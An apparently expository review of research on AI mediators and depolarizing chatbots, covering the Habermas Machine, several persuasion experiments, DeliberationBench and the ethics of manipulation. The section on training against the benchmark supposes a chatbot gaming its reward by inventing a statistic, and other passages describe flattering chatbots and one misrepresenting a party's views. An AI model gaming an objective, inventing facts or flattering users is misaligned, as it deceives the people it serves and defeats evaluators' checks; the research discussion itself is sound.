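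Participants in the 2024 study rated the AI's statements as more informative than the human mediators' statements, so vagueness doesn't seem to have been a particular problem in groups of five. Tessler and colleagues concede that this may not hold for larger groups, where optimizing for endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance." They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the results in clusters of ten tables, and then combining the clusters. People can read the statements at every level, which makes the process easier to check, but details can be lost at each of the three stages.

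A small experiment shows how people can raise support for a proposal without improving it. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had 44 students write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model predicted how much 90 previously interviewed people would support each version, and the students tried to raise the total. Some students could listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their reasons, while a randomly assigned control group saw only how support was distributed.

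Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%, but the statements by students who had heard the clips were much more likely to acknowledge other viewpoints. The experiment therefore shows that support can rise equally with or without attention to other people's reasons. One student in the control group described trying to sound neutral by adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself." This single comment does not show that vagueness was the usual way of raising support, and the two groups' statements did not differ significantly in how specific they were.

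Ravi and colleagues scored the statements with a formula that could also serve as a check on a mediator:

$$Q = V \cdot \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{S}{3} + \frac{J}{2} + P\right)$$

Here *V* is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for an irrelevant one. *S* is specificity, from 0 for no clear stance to 3 for several connected details. *J* measures how well the statement justifies its position, from 0 to 2, and *P* is 1 if it acknowledges opposing views. Draft B has a limit and a linked exception but no reasons, so it could score 3 for *S* and 0 for both *J* and *P*, giving a *Q* of 0.33. Draft C has no clear stance and no reasons, but it also gets 0.33 if a coder decides that mentioning both tenants and owners acknowledges opposing views. To detect vagueness, a developer should look at the specificity score separately.

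Low and colleagues used a scale designed for this purpose, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Draft C would score 1, and draft B perhaps 3, since it doesn't say who would enforce the limit or when the limit would start. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged how actionable each statement was and whether it represented the agents' views better than a baseline statement that a single model wrote without special instructions.

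| | Preferred to baseline (GPT) | Preferred to baseline (Claude) | Actionability (GPT) | Actionability (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly actionable. The GPT judge's scores strongly support this, but the Claude judge rated the specific statements nearly as representative and about twice as actionable. With only ten discussions and no human judges, it is unclear which judge is closer to the truth. The actionability scale still looks useful, because both judges scored the specific statements much higher on it. A developer could require a minimum actionability score before a draft enters the election, or have a model make the winning statement more specific and then ask the group to vote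 again.

Even a specificity score describes only the text, not whether the people who endorsed it agree about what it means. A more direct check would be to ask each of them how the statement applies to a particular case. After Ruth, Omar and Priya endorse draft C, someone could ask them whether it allows an owner to raise the rent by 10% mid-tenancy. If Ruth says yes and Omar says no, they agree on the wording but not on what it means in this case. For draft B, all three should say no. This check would require new cases for every issue, and a mediator trained on the answers might learn to be precise only about the kinds of cases it was trained on.

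## Chatbots designed to reduce polarization

The Habermas Machine writes one statement for a whole group. Other researchers have built chatbots that talk with one person at a time and try to leave that person less polarized, but they define "less polarized" differently. After a chat about the rent cap, Ruth's support might move from 2 toward 5, the middle of the scale. She might stay at 2 but feel warmer toward the cap's supporters. Or she might learn why tenants want the cap without changing her position or feelings. A chatbot can achieve one of these without the others, so it matters which one the researchers rewarded and which ones they measured.

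### Helping two people argue more politely

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which people with opposing views on gun control chatted online with each other, not with a chatbot. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early language model, suggested more considerate ways for one person to word a message before sending it. The suggestions improved how people rated the conversation and increased "democratic reciprocity," a willingness to grant opponents the same right to argue their case. They did not change people's views on gun policy, which was not an aim of the experiment.

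With this design, Ruth would still have to answer a real tenant, who would still supply his own reasons. The software does part of a moderator's job and has the same main difficulty, which is finding two opponents willing to talk at the same time.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), the closest later test, used a different design, in which a bot joined a chatroom to find and add arguments that nobody had made. In two preregistered experiments, the bot widened the range of arguments, and telling people that it was an AI made no significant difference. This bot acts more like the briefing in a Deliberative Poll, and its builders have to decide which arguments count as missing.

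### Moving people to the middle of a scale

In most later designs, each participant talks only with a chatbot, not with another person. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments from ZEW, a German economic research institute. In December 2024, Walter asked Americans what the next administration should do about aid to Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter excluded people who chose 4 (keep the current level), and the remaining 811 could chat with GPT-4o for six minutes.

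The model was instructed to lead half of the participants to option 4. It had one list of fact-checked arguments for people who chose an option below 4 and another for people who chose one above it. If someone who chose 7 wouldn't accept 4, the model was to try for 6. With the other half, it was instructed to validate people's opinions and make them more confident in those opinions.

| After the chat | Told to move people to the center | Told to confirm their views |
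|---|---|---|
| Moved closer to the center | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Moved further away | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Kept the same position | 62.1% | 83.7% |

The first group moved an average of 0.39 points further toward the center than the second. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 points to 1.58 in the first group and barely changed in the second.

Walter calls the comparison chatbot neutral, but its instructions describe a chatbot that flatters users. If it had pushed people toward the extremes, the depolarizing chatbot would have looked more effective than it was. That doesn't seem to have happened, since slightly more of the comparison chatbot's users moved toward the center than away from it.

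In August 2025, Walter tested whether the conversation itself moderated people's views. People gave their opinion on reducing immigration. Some then chatted with GPT-4o, and others with a person on the opposite side who would earn a $1 bonus for changing their mind. A third group only read a page with the ten arguments available to the model and the human persuaders, five for each side. Distance from the center fell by 0.14 points with the chatbot, 0.10 with the human (not significant) and 0.24 with the page.

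The differences between the three are not significant, but nothing here suggests that a chatbot works better than a sheet of paper. People enjoyed the chatbot most, but everyone who read the sheet saw both sides' arguments, an advantage that the distances don't measure.

This experiment had no untreated group, and Walter had again excluded everyone at the center. Someone who starts at 7 and answers a little carelessly the second time can only move toward the center, so some of the movement might have happened anyway.

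The chatbot used more arguments than the human persuaders did, but each additional argument was associated with about 0.1 points less movement. By contrast, in the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models that made more claims persuaded more. Walter's result is a correlation within the chatbot group, and the model may have kept arguing with the people who resisted it.

### What is wrong with the middle

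Walter chose the midpoint because people agree that depolarization is good but disagree once someone names a position. The center of the scale isn't neutral on questions of fact, though this disagreement makes it look like a neutral default.

Suppose a nearby city capped rents, and new building fell by 30% over the next five years. Ruth has this right, but Omar, the tenant, thinks building didn't fall. A chatbot that moves both their estimates to 15% ends their disagreement, but their combined error is still 30 points, because Omar's estimate gets 15 points better and Ruth's gets 15 points worse.

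There is something to be said for meeting halfway. If two people's estimates are *a* and *b*, the truth is *t*, and they both move to the midpoint *m*, then

$$2\,|m - t| \;\le\; |a - t| + |b - t|, \qquad m = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

If two people who disagree on an estimate both move to the midpoint, their combined error can't go up, and it goes down if the truth lies strictly between their original estimates. So moving to the midpoint is reasonable when neither knows who is better informed.

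The guarantee depends on having equal numbers on each side. If nine people in ten share Ruth's correct belief and one shares Omar's, the average error is 3 points. Moving everyone to 15% raises the average error to 15 points. If nine in ten share Omar's belief, the same move cuts the average error from 27 points to 15. A chatbot told to aim for the middle would move people to 15% in both cases, because its objective doesn't depend on what happened to building.

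There is even less reason to favor the middle of a survey scale, because whoever writes the question decides where it falls, and it isn't the average of anyone's estimates. On Walter's Ukraine scale, the center meant keeping aid at its current level. If the United States had been sending twice as much aid, the "moderate" answer would have been to keep sending that much. On the immigration scale, the center was "In between," which doesn't specify a policy. Someone who moves there may have found a compromise or may just have become unsure.

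Questions like aid to Ukraine are largely about values and risk, so there may be no correct answer for a chatbot to move people away from. The problem is with the reasons it gives them. Walter's instructions had the model tell people who wanted less aid that America doesn't pay much, about 0.35% of its GDP, and tell people who wanted more aid that America pays a lot, about $175 billion. Both figures may be accurate, but two people could leave these chats agreeing about aid without knowing that they had heard opposite accounts of what it costs.

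Deliberation often doesn't move people to the middle either. During the Dallas weekend, Republicans moved further from the center on giving newborns a government bond, even as the gap between the parties narrowed. An objective that rewards movement toward the midpoint would have penalized their shift.

For factual questions, a developer could reward a chatbot for moving users' beliefs closer to the best evidence, and accept that sometimes only one side will have to change its mind. For other questions, it is hard to see why the chatbot should steer users toward any particular view.

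### Listening, and saying something unexpected

Feelings toward opponents are a different target, and they seem to depend more on how a chatbot argues. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments run in early 2025 with 1,035 Americans. Each person discussed the issue they held the most extreme view on, out of Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy. GPT-4o mini argued against their view in one of three styles. The first was blunt. The second was receptive, so it hedged, acknowledged the person's points and avoided flat contradiction. The third added active listening to the receptive style, mainly by ending each message with a question. A control group chatted pleasantly about firefighters.

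Compared with the firefighter chat, the listening and blunt versions reduced the extremity of people's views by almost the same amount, 0.27 SD and 0.28 SD respectively, or roughly 0.3 points on the 11-point scale.

People did feel warmer toward those who disagreed with them after the listening version. Their thermometer ratings improved by 0.23 SD more than after the firefighter chat and 0.55 SD more than after the blunt version. More than half of the 0.55 SD gap seems to come from the blunt version making feelings worse. But on another measure, which asked whether opponents were selfish, intelligent and so on, the listening version's advantage was 0.31 SD over both. The blunt version did about as well there as the firefighter chat, so its harm is less certain than the benefit of listening.

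Hruschka and Appel also measured opinions by their distance from the center, but they argue that depolarizing a debate isn't worthwhile when one side's position is racist, sexist or otherwise opposed to a democratic constitution. They picked four issues where they thought moderation was reasonable. That is more defensible than treating the midpoint as the goal on every issue, though someone has to decide which issues qualify.

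*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can reduce polarization by surprising people. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political topic and wrote down their position. They then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which was randomly assigned to speak as a member of their own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with them. The table compares each of the other three combinations with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed. Warmth is in thermometer degrees, satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

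| Chatbot's role | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Gap in warmth | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who disagreed | −2.3* | +0.9 | −3.1* | −0.80* |
| Opponent who agreed | −1.0* | +4.3* | −5.3* | −0.28* |
| Opponent who disagreed | −0.7 | +2.3* | −3.0* | −0.71* |

A chatbot acting as a disagreeing ally and one acting as an agreeing opponent both reduced affective polarization. The agreeing opponent did so mainly by making people like the other party more, while the disagreeing ally mainly made them like their own party less. The result for the disagreeing opponent disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. Nobody's own position changed much in any condition.

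People were most satisfied with the ally who agreed with them, so training on satisfaction ratings would favor that one.

The agreeing opponent could misrepresent what the other party believes. Its instructions told it to open with "From the viewpoint of many Republicans" (or Democrats) and then agree with whatever the participant had written. If a Democrat had written that the government should ban all private guns, the chatbot would have claimed that many Republicans agreed. Afterward, participants thought the parties were 9.6 points closer on their issue, on a 100-point scale. Partisans often exaggerate how far apart the parties are, so this may have made their estimates more accurate on average, but the experiment didn't compare those estimates with party members' actual views. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot as a tool for studying how contact works, not as something to release.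 A public version would need survey data to support each claim about what party members believe.

### Asking questions instead of giving answers

A chatbot can avoid supplying slanted facts by supplying none. *Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) tested this at Stanford with 5,000 participants in two experiments, using a chatbot that held a "Socratic" dialogue. According to *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), a registration that matches the first experiment, the model was instructed to ask open-ended questions about the person's argument and give no answers or opinions of its own.

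The first experiment was about whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns. The Socratic chatbot moderated extreme positions significantly more than writing a paragraph alone did. It also moderated them more than a chatbot that helped people manage their emotions or one that only corrected their grammar. These comparisons are unusually good because they separate the effect of the chatbot's questions from the effects of thinking alone, calming down or using any chatbot.

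The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter ID, with only the grammar corrector for comparison. People with extreme views again moderated them. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, whereas Walter found no significant effect on behavior. The effect was largest for abortion, where the parties had initially agreed most, and was concentrated among people who had been unsure of their views or had little contact with the other party.

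This chatbot doesn't argue for a position, but the measure of success still favors the middle of the scale. If Ruth answered every question, found that her reasons held up and stayed at 2, she would count as a failure. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) suggests that guided reflection may matter more than giving people superior arguments. Neither experiment compared the Socratic chatbot with one that argued, so that remains a guess. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in July 2025 Washington, D.C., became the first American city to adopt deliberation.io, the platform that Enríquez used.

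In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own view on questions such as whether every voter should be able to vote by mail. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, either as an adversarial debater or as a more cooperative partner. The rest wrote an essay alone.

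Overall, the chatbot did not reduce affective polarization more than the essay. But when people defended their own view, the chatbot moved their opinions 0.43 SD further toward the other side than the essay did, and it may also have improved their feelings toward opponents (0.33 SD, *p* = 0.058). It had no advantage over the essay when people played devil's advocate.

A likely reason is that the chatbot always took the side opposite the participant's. If Ruth argues for the rent cap despite opposing it, the chatbot replies with the arguments against it that she already believes. A cooperative tone helped somewhat in this situation, reducing affective polarization by 0.26 SD more than an adversarial debate did.

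Only 58 people wrote essays, split between the two kinds. That is too few to show that chatbots and essays work equally well, and the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either. Still, the results give reason not to assume that adding an AI to an exercise improves it.

### What was left after a month

Walter surveyed the Ukraine participants again about 29 days later, using a different account name and a new layout so they wouldn't connect the two surveys. About 70% answered, and those who had talked with the depolarizing chatbot were still significantly closer to the center. The people who answered had originally moved about as much as everyone else, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the lasting difference. There was no follow-up for immigration.

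Kim and colleagues also disguised their second survey, which they ran at least four weeks after the first, and 82% of participants returned. The differences in warmth were gone. The only effect still significant was that people who had met a disagreeing ally saw their own party as 3.9 points further from their position. People who had met an agreeing opponent still placed the other party 4.6 points closer to themselves, down from 11.3, but this was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

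The Socratic study found mixed results on whether the effects lasted a month, and little effect on issues that people hadn't discussed. Hruschka and Appel measured all outcomes right after the chat.

Changes in opinion may therefore last longer than changes in feeling. That would fit the persuasion experiments, in which over a third of the change in opinion remained after a month. Ruth might remember a figure about building for weeks, while her goodwill from one pleasant chat could fade as she reads other things about tenants. But the Ukraine study and the one on surprise differed in topic, chatbot and comparison group, and any of those differences could be the reason. A month is also a short time, and the changes in policy opinions from the Dallas weekend had mostly faded after ten months.

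Kim and colleagues suggest that people may need repeated conversations, but the little evidence on repetition isn't encouraging. Zhu and colleagues had people repeat the same exercise two weeks later on a new topic. Those who had defended their own view reported a greater general tendency to take other people's perspectives after the first session, but no further gain after the second. People also have to want to come back. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot did better than their blunt one in this respect, since its users were 0.29 SD more willing to talk with a human opponent.

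### Who measured understanding

Walter, Zhu and colleagues, and Enríquez each measured something close to a better grasp of the other side's reasons.

Walter asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how well they could understand someone with an entirely different opinion. In the Ukraine experiment, the depolarizing group's ratings were higher than the comparison group's both before the chats (70.2 against 67.8) and after. Walter counts the difference afterward as a gain, but the test compared only the final ratings. In the immigration experiment, average ratings fell in all three groups, by 2.7 points with the chatbot (not significant), 4.6 with a human and 3.8 with the page.

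People's ratings of how well they understand the other side may fall for a good reason. Someone who thought the other side was merely greedy may encounter an argument that greed doesn't explain, and realize that they understand the other side less well than they had supposed. This is a reason to distrust both increases and decreases in these ratings.

Zhu and colleagues used questionnaires about taking the other side's perspective. Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with the chatbot scored 0.74 SD higher than those who wrote an essay, but among people who played devil's advocate, the chatbot group scored 0.53 SD lower. Someone making the case for a view they oppose may therefore do better to write it out alone than to have a chatbot argue against it. The devil's advocates who used the chatbot did report a slightly greater general tendency to take others' perspectives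 two weeks later, but this finding was exploratory and the comparison group had ten people.

Enríquez looked at what people wrote and found that the Socratic chats moderated views by getting people to consider more alternative perspectives, without improving the quality of their arguments. Such writing is better evidence than a self-rating, though a person can mention the other side's perspective and still get it wrong.

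The remaining two studies measured related outcomes. Kim and colleagues asked people where they thought each party stood, but not what they thought its reasons were. Hruschka and Appel measured intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one's own view might be wrong, and found that the listening chatbot raised it by 0.26 SD. But when participants in their second experiment then replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, those who had talked with the listening chatbot were no more receptive than the other participants.

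None of these studies reports asking people on the other side of an issue to judge how well a participant explained their view. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' study wrote essays against their own views, so the researchers would only have needed to show those essays to people who hold the opposing views and ask them to judge.

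## DeliberationBench: comparing chatbot influence with deliberation

Anyone who builds a depolarizing chatbot has to decide how a good conversation should change a person's opinions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using the opinion changes seen in Deliberative Polls as the standard. For example, it is some reassurance about a chatbot if it shifts people's views on a rent cap much as a Deliberative Poll on rent caps shifted its participants' views, while a shift in the opposite direction should be investigated.

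People who disagree about the cap, and about which way a chatbot should move Ruth, can still accept this benchmark as long as they agree that a Deliberative Poll is a fair way to change someone's mind.

### Four polls and six chatbots

The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in the United States or with American participants.

| Poll | US participants | Proposals used |
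|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | 9, on taxes and benefits |
| Climate and energy, 2021 | 962 | 12 |
| Democratic reform, 2022 | 582 | 8, on voting |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 393 | 36, on how chatbots should behave |

More than half the proposals are about chatbots because Hewitt and colleagues wanted recent polls on subjects where the facts hadn't changed much. They left out immigration for that reason and accepted some questions that matter less to voters.

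They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each one a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic before and after the conversation.

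The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers wanted to measure the models' ordinary behavior, so they instructed the models only to keep their own names secret. But they also gave each participant an editable opening message saying that the participant wanted to explore their own views and would like a discussion partner. A conversation that opens with a request for help winning an argument about taxes may go very differently.

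### Average shifts that resembled the polls'

For each proposal, the researchers compared the change in the average rating after the chats with the shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls tended to gain more in the chats. The association was significant for the US policy questions (*p* = 0.02) and for the questions about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). It also held within party groups, which suggests that the models weren't just pushing Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

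The travel group showed no significant association (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the match came from discussing the topic, not just from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice. That is probably right, but the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, versus about 255 in the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a similar association would have been harder to detect.

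A *p*-value doesn't measure how close the match was, and the paper's text doesn't give the size of the correlation. As a rough estimate, these *p*-values would imply correlations of about 0.43 for US policy and 0.42 for chatbots if each proposal were an independent data point in a simple test. The real correlations could be higher, because the same people rated all the proposals on a topic, and a test that accounts for this needs a stronger correlation to reach the same *p*-value.

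Noise also lowers the measured correlation. If 70% of the variation in each set of average shifts were real and the rest were chance, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.42. But even a correlation of 0.6 would leave most of the variation between proposals unexplained, so the result supports only a broad resemblance.

A correlation doesn't guarantee that opinions moved in the same direction, either. Suppose a poll changed support for three proposals by +2, +1 and 0 points, and a chatbot changed it by 0, −0.5 and −1. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the chatbot didn't raise support for any proposal. Developers using the benchmark should also check the direction of each shift.

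The six models influenced people in similar ways, with no significant differences overall. The evidence for this similarity is limited, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. The researchers find the similarity encouraging because no model seemed to have an unusual influence. But they also cite research showing that models tend to share political biases, and a bias shared by all six would also make their influence similar.

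Users' ratings of the models differed much more. They rated GPT-5 lower than most of the others and found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable. So a developer can't use satisfaction ratings to tell whether a chatbot is moving opinions in an unusual direction.

### Disagreement that didn't narrow

Less reassuringly, the spread of opinion on each proposal, measured by its standard deviation on the 0–10 scale, rose in the chats by 0.11 points for proposals on US policy and 0.10 for those on chatbots. It had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed in the chats (+0.03, *p* = 0.71).

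In an invented example, Ruth, Priya and Omar rate a housing proposal before and after either a poll or private chats. Their average ratings can match in the two cases even though disagreement grows in one and shrinks in the other.

| | Ruth | Priya | Omar | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| After a poll | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| After private chats | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

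The average rises by one point both times, so the benchmark's main comparison treats the poll and the chats as identical.

The spread of ratings increased significantly from before the chats to after, but this increase did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). The experiment therefore shows that the chats did not reproduce the narrowing seen in the polls, but the evidence that they widened the spread is inconclusive.

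Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. The trials of flattering chatbots give this explanation mixed support, since GPT-4o did not make views significantly more extreme when it wasn't instructed to flatter.

Alternatively, people may have gotten different information. Everyone in a Deliberative Poll reads the same briefing, while each chatbot user chooses what to ask. Ruth might ask about repair costs and Omar about evictions, and both could get accurate answers, without flattery, that moved their views further apart. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign some users a chatbot that covers the same arguments with everyone and others a chatbot instructed not to flatter.

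Failing to narrow disagreement isn't always a fault. Goyal and colleagues found that in Meta's 2022 poll, the spread of opinion among people who had deliberated grew on 28 of 71 questions. In the 2023 poll, which supplies the benchmark's chatbot questions, it grew on only 4 of 44. Both polls used the same procedure, but a benchmark built on the earlier one would have set a different standard for disagreement.

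### Does the polling procedure deserve this role?

The argument for the benchmark has three premises: the polling procedure is a legitimate way to change opinions, a chatbot that produces the same changes is probably influencing people acceptably, and a chatbot that produces different changes deserves investigation.

To support the first premise, Hewitt and colleagues argue that the procedure has no built-in political side, that participants learn about the subject, and that they change their minds mainly because they hear reasons they accept. *Deliberative Distortions* offers some support. It examined 2,601 group-issue combinations from 21 Deliberative Polls and found that groups did not routinely become more uniform or more extreme, or move toward the views of their socially advantaged members.

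It is harder to show that reasons cause the changes. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analyzed a three-day poll of 348 Europeans in 2009. (This is David Sanders, not the Lynn Sanders who criticized deliberation.) Participants became more liberal on immigration, greener, and more favorable to the European Union. The study tested five explanations:

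- the kind of people who attend such events
- gains in political knowledge
- the quality of the discussion
- pressure to conform in small groups
- the influence of the experts and politicians

None was satisfactory. The study relied largely on what participants reported about the event, so good reasons could have changed minds without the data showing it. *Change for the Better*, which also tested how deliberation changes opinions, found "substantial, though qualified, support" for several claims of deliberative theory. The premise is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it holds for the four polls in the benchmark.

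Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked for a political slant in how participants in earlier polls changed their views. They took 65 survey statements, unrelated to the benchmark's 65 proposals, on which views had changed significantly. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated the values in each statement. Growth in support for a statement had almost no correlation with how liberal it was (0.02), but had a correlation of 0.21 with how cosmopolitan it was, meaning how far its concerns extended beyond national borders. They also found weaker signs that participants moved toward egalitarian and collectivist statements.

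The sample was small and left out every question on which opinion hadn't moved. Still, a nationalist could fairly ask why a chatbot should get credit for reproducing this drift. The drift might reflect better information, since the link with cosmopolitanism was stronger for factual beliefs (0.43). Or a process in which strangers look for a common good may favor some values from the start. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure is free of bias and that the standard is rooted in Western liberal democracy.

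### What a match can and can't show

Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, but it compares results, and a chatbot can match a poll's results without following any part of its procedure. In their post for the Cosmos Institute, they concede that a model could move users in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side of an issue.

A chatbot wouldn't need much skill to match the polls. One biased toward climate action and against a government bond for newborns would match them on those questions even if it never mentioned an opposing argument.

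*Can LLMs deliberate?* found that groups of language models can produce high-quality discussion while covering a much narrower range of perspectives than human groups (6.5 against 18.8 on its measure). The models' opinions also spread out as they talked, whereas the human groups' opinions converged. The models were talking to each other, not to users, but this is another case where imitated deliberation resembles real deliberation on one measure and differs on others.

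The benchmark also assumes that a different random sample would have shifted in roughly the same way. If a second group of voters had met in Dallas and moved differently on taxes, a chatbot could pass or fail depending on which group the researchers used. Repeating a poll with a fresh sample would test this, but it would be expensive.

For these reasons, the researchers want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a chatbot increases belief in true information and whether it represents different viewpoints fairly. A chatbot that argued only for climate action might pass the benchmark, but it should fail the fairness test.

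### When a difference is a false alarm

A chatbot's effect on opinion can also differ from a poll's because the chatbot informs people better. Suppose participants in a 2021 poll turned against a rent cap after an expert predicted that housing construction would collapse, but five years later construction in the capped cities had held up. A chatbot that reports this may raise support for the cap, and the benchmark would count the increase against the chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend investigating large differences one at a time.

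The paper adds that differences that would benefit the chatbot's maker deserve particular suspicion. The poll's questions about chatbots can reveal such differences. One asks whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed." If poll participants had turned against this and users of a company's chatbot came to favor it, the company would need to explain why.

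Old polls make false alarms more likely. The 2023 forum covered chatbots that mostly answered questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) explains that by the next forum, in October 2024, users had begun to explore AI agents, and the forum's questions changed to reflect this. The lab's two AI polls in late 2025 could add questions to the benchmark, but they don't show whether the 2019 results on taxes still hold. Checking that would require someone to keep paying for new polls on old subjects.

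### Why developers shouldn't train on it

The researchers say that the benchmark is not a training target and that a perfect correlation isn't ideal. They treat a correlation near zero as a cause for concern, and a negative one even more so.

Suppose average support for a rent cap fell by one point in a Deliberative Poll. The developer rewards a chatbot for reproducing that change in each user:

$$R = -(\Delta_{\text{user}} - \Delta_{\text{poll}})^2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{poll}} = -1$$

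The reward is highest, at zero, when a user's rating falls by exactly one point. The chatbot gets this maximum reward with both Ruth and Omar. It tells Ruth that owners will sell and building will slow, and her rating drops from 2 to 1. It gives Omar an invented statistic about empty flats, which lowers his rating from 8 to 7.

In a real poll, Ruth would have heard from a tenant whose child had to change schools in the middle of the year. The chatbot gets no reward for mentioning this, and would lose a point if the story kept her at 2. It has learned to reproduce the poll's result without the reasoning that led to it. Ruth and Omar are also still six points apart, even though their average matches the poll's.

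The developer could add a target for the gap, but the chatbot would then learn to hit that target too. Keeping some poll results secret would catch a chatbot that had memorized the others, but not one that had become good at guessing how a poll would turn out and then arguing people toward that result.

Training on the benchmark would also make it useless as a test. How much a match should reassure anyone depends on how much likelier it is from an acceptable chatbot than from a bad one:

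$$\frac{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{acceptable})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{acceptable})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{bad})}$$

Suppose an inspector thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be acceptable or bad, and that 80% of acceptable chatbots but only 30% of bad ones would match the polls. A match raises the odds that the chatbot is acceptable to 8 to 3, or about 73%. If every developer trains for a match and succeeds, both percentages become 100, and a match leaves the inspector's estimate at 50%.

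The temptation may grow as the test becomes easier to run. Running an experiment with thousands of people for every new model is slow, so the researchers plan to develop simulated users, check them against human data, and recruit real people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. That would make routine monitoring practical. It would also give developers an automatic score they could compute as often as training requires.

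## When optimizing for understanding becomes manipulation

A feed or chatbot rewarded for changing how people see their opponents can do it by informing people, charming them or lying to them. Lying is plainly manipulation, but a system that uses only true material and picks it for its effect is harder to judge.

Suppose a platform changes its ranking, without telling Ruth, to show her more likable opponents. Many of the tenants' campaigners she used to see insulted landlords. Now she sees campaigners who post about their dogs and thank their plumbers. Every post is genuine, and after a month her rating of the campaigners has risen from 30 degrees to 35.

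In 2012, Facebook ran a similar test, which Sunstein recounts in *Manipulation*. The company altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. It showed some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words, and checked whether the emotions they displayed changed.

### Is the likable feed manipulative?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying.

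Ruth can't tell from her screen what the ranking left out, so the influence is covert. It also exploits a common weakness, which is that people judge a whole group by the members they happen to see. Susser and colleagues consider it "plausibly manipulative" to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, because diners don't notice, but they don't object to nutrition labels, which help people think. Ruth's feed is more like the food placement than the labels. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge can still be justified if it does enough good.

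The platform could reply that some post has to come first, and that the old ranking influenced Ruth too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) answers a similar defense of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out the door. The entry also points out that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though everybody notices them, which is a problem for the hidden-influence view.

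The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgment. On this account, whether Ruth's new feed manipulates her depends on what tenants' campaigners are really like. Suppose 20% of their posts insult landlords, but 60% of the ones in her old feed did. If the new ranking lowers the share to 20%, it corrects her mistaken impression of the campaigners, but if it lowers the share to zero, it gives her a different mistaken impression.

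This requires someone to know the right answer, which is easier for the share of insults than for how warmly Ruth should feel. An earlier version of Noggle's account, which Werner (2024) criticizes in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, relied on what the influencer considered a mistake. That version is little help with a ranking formula, because a formula has no beliefs about what is a mistake.

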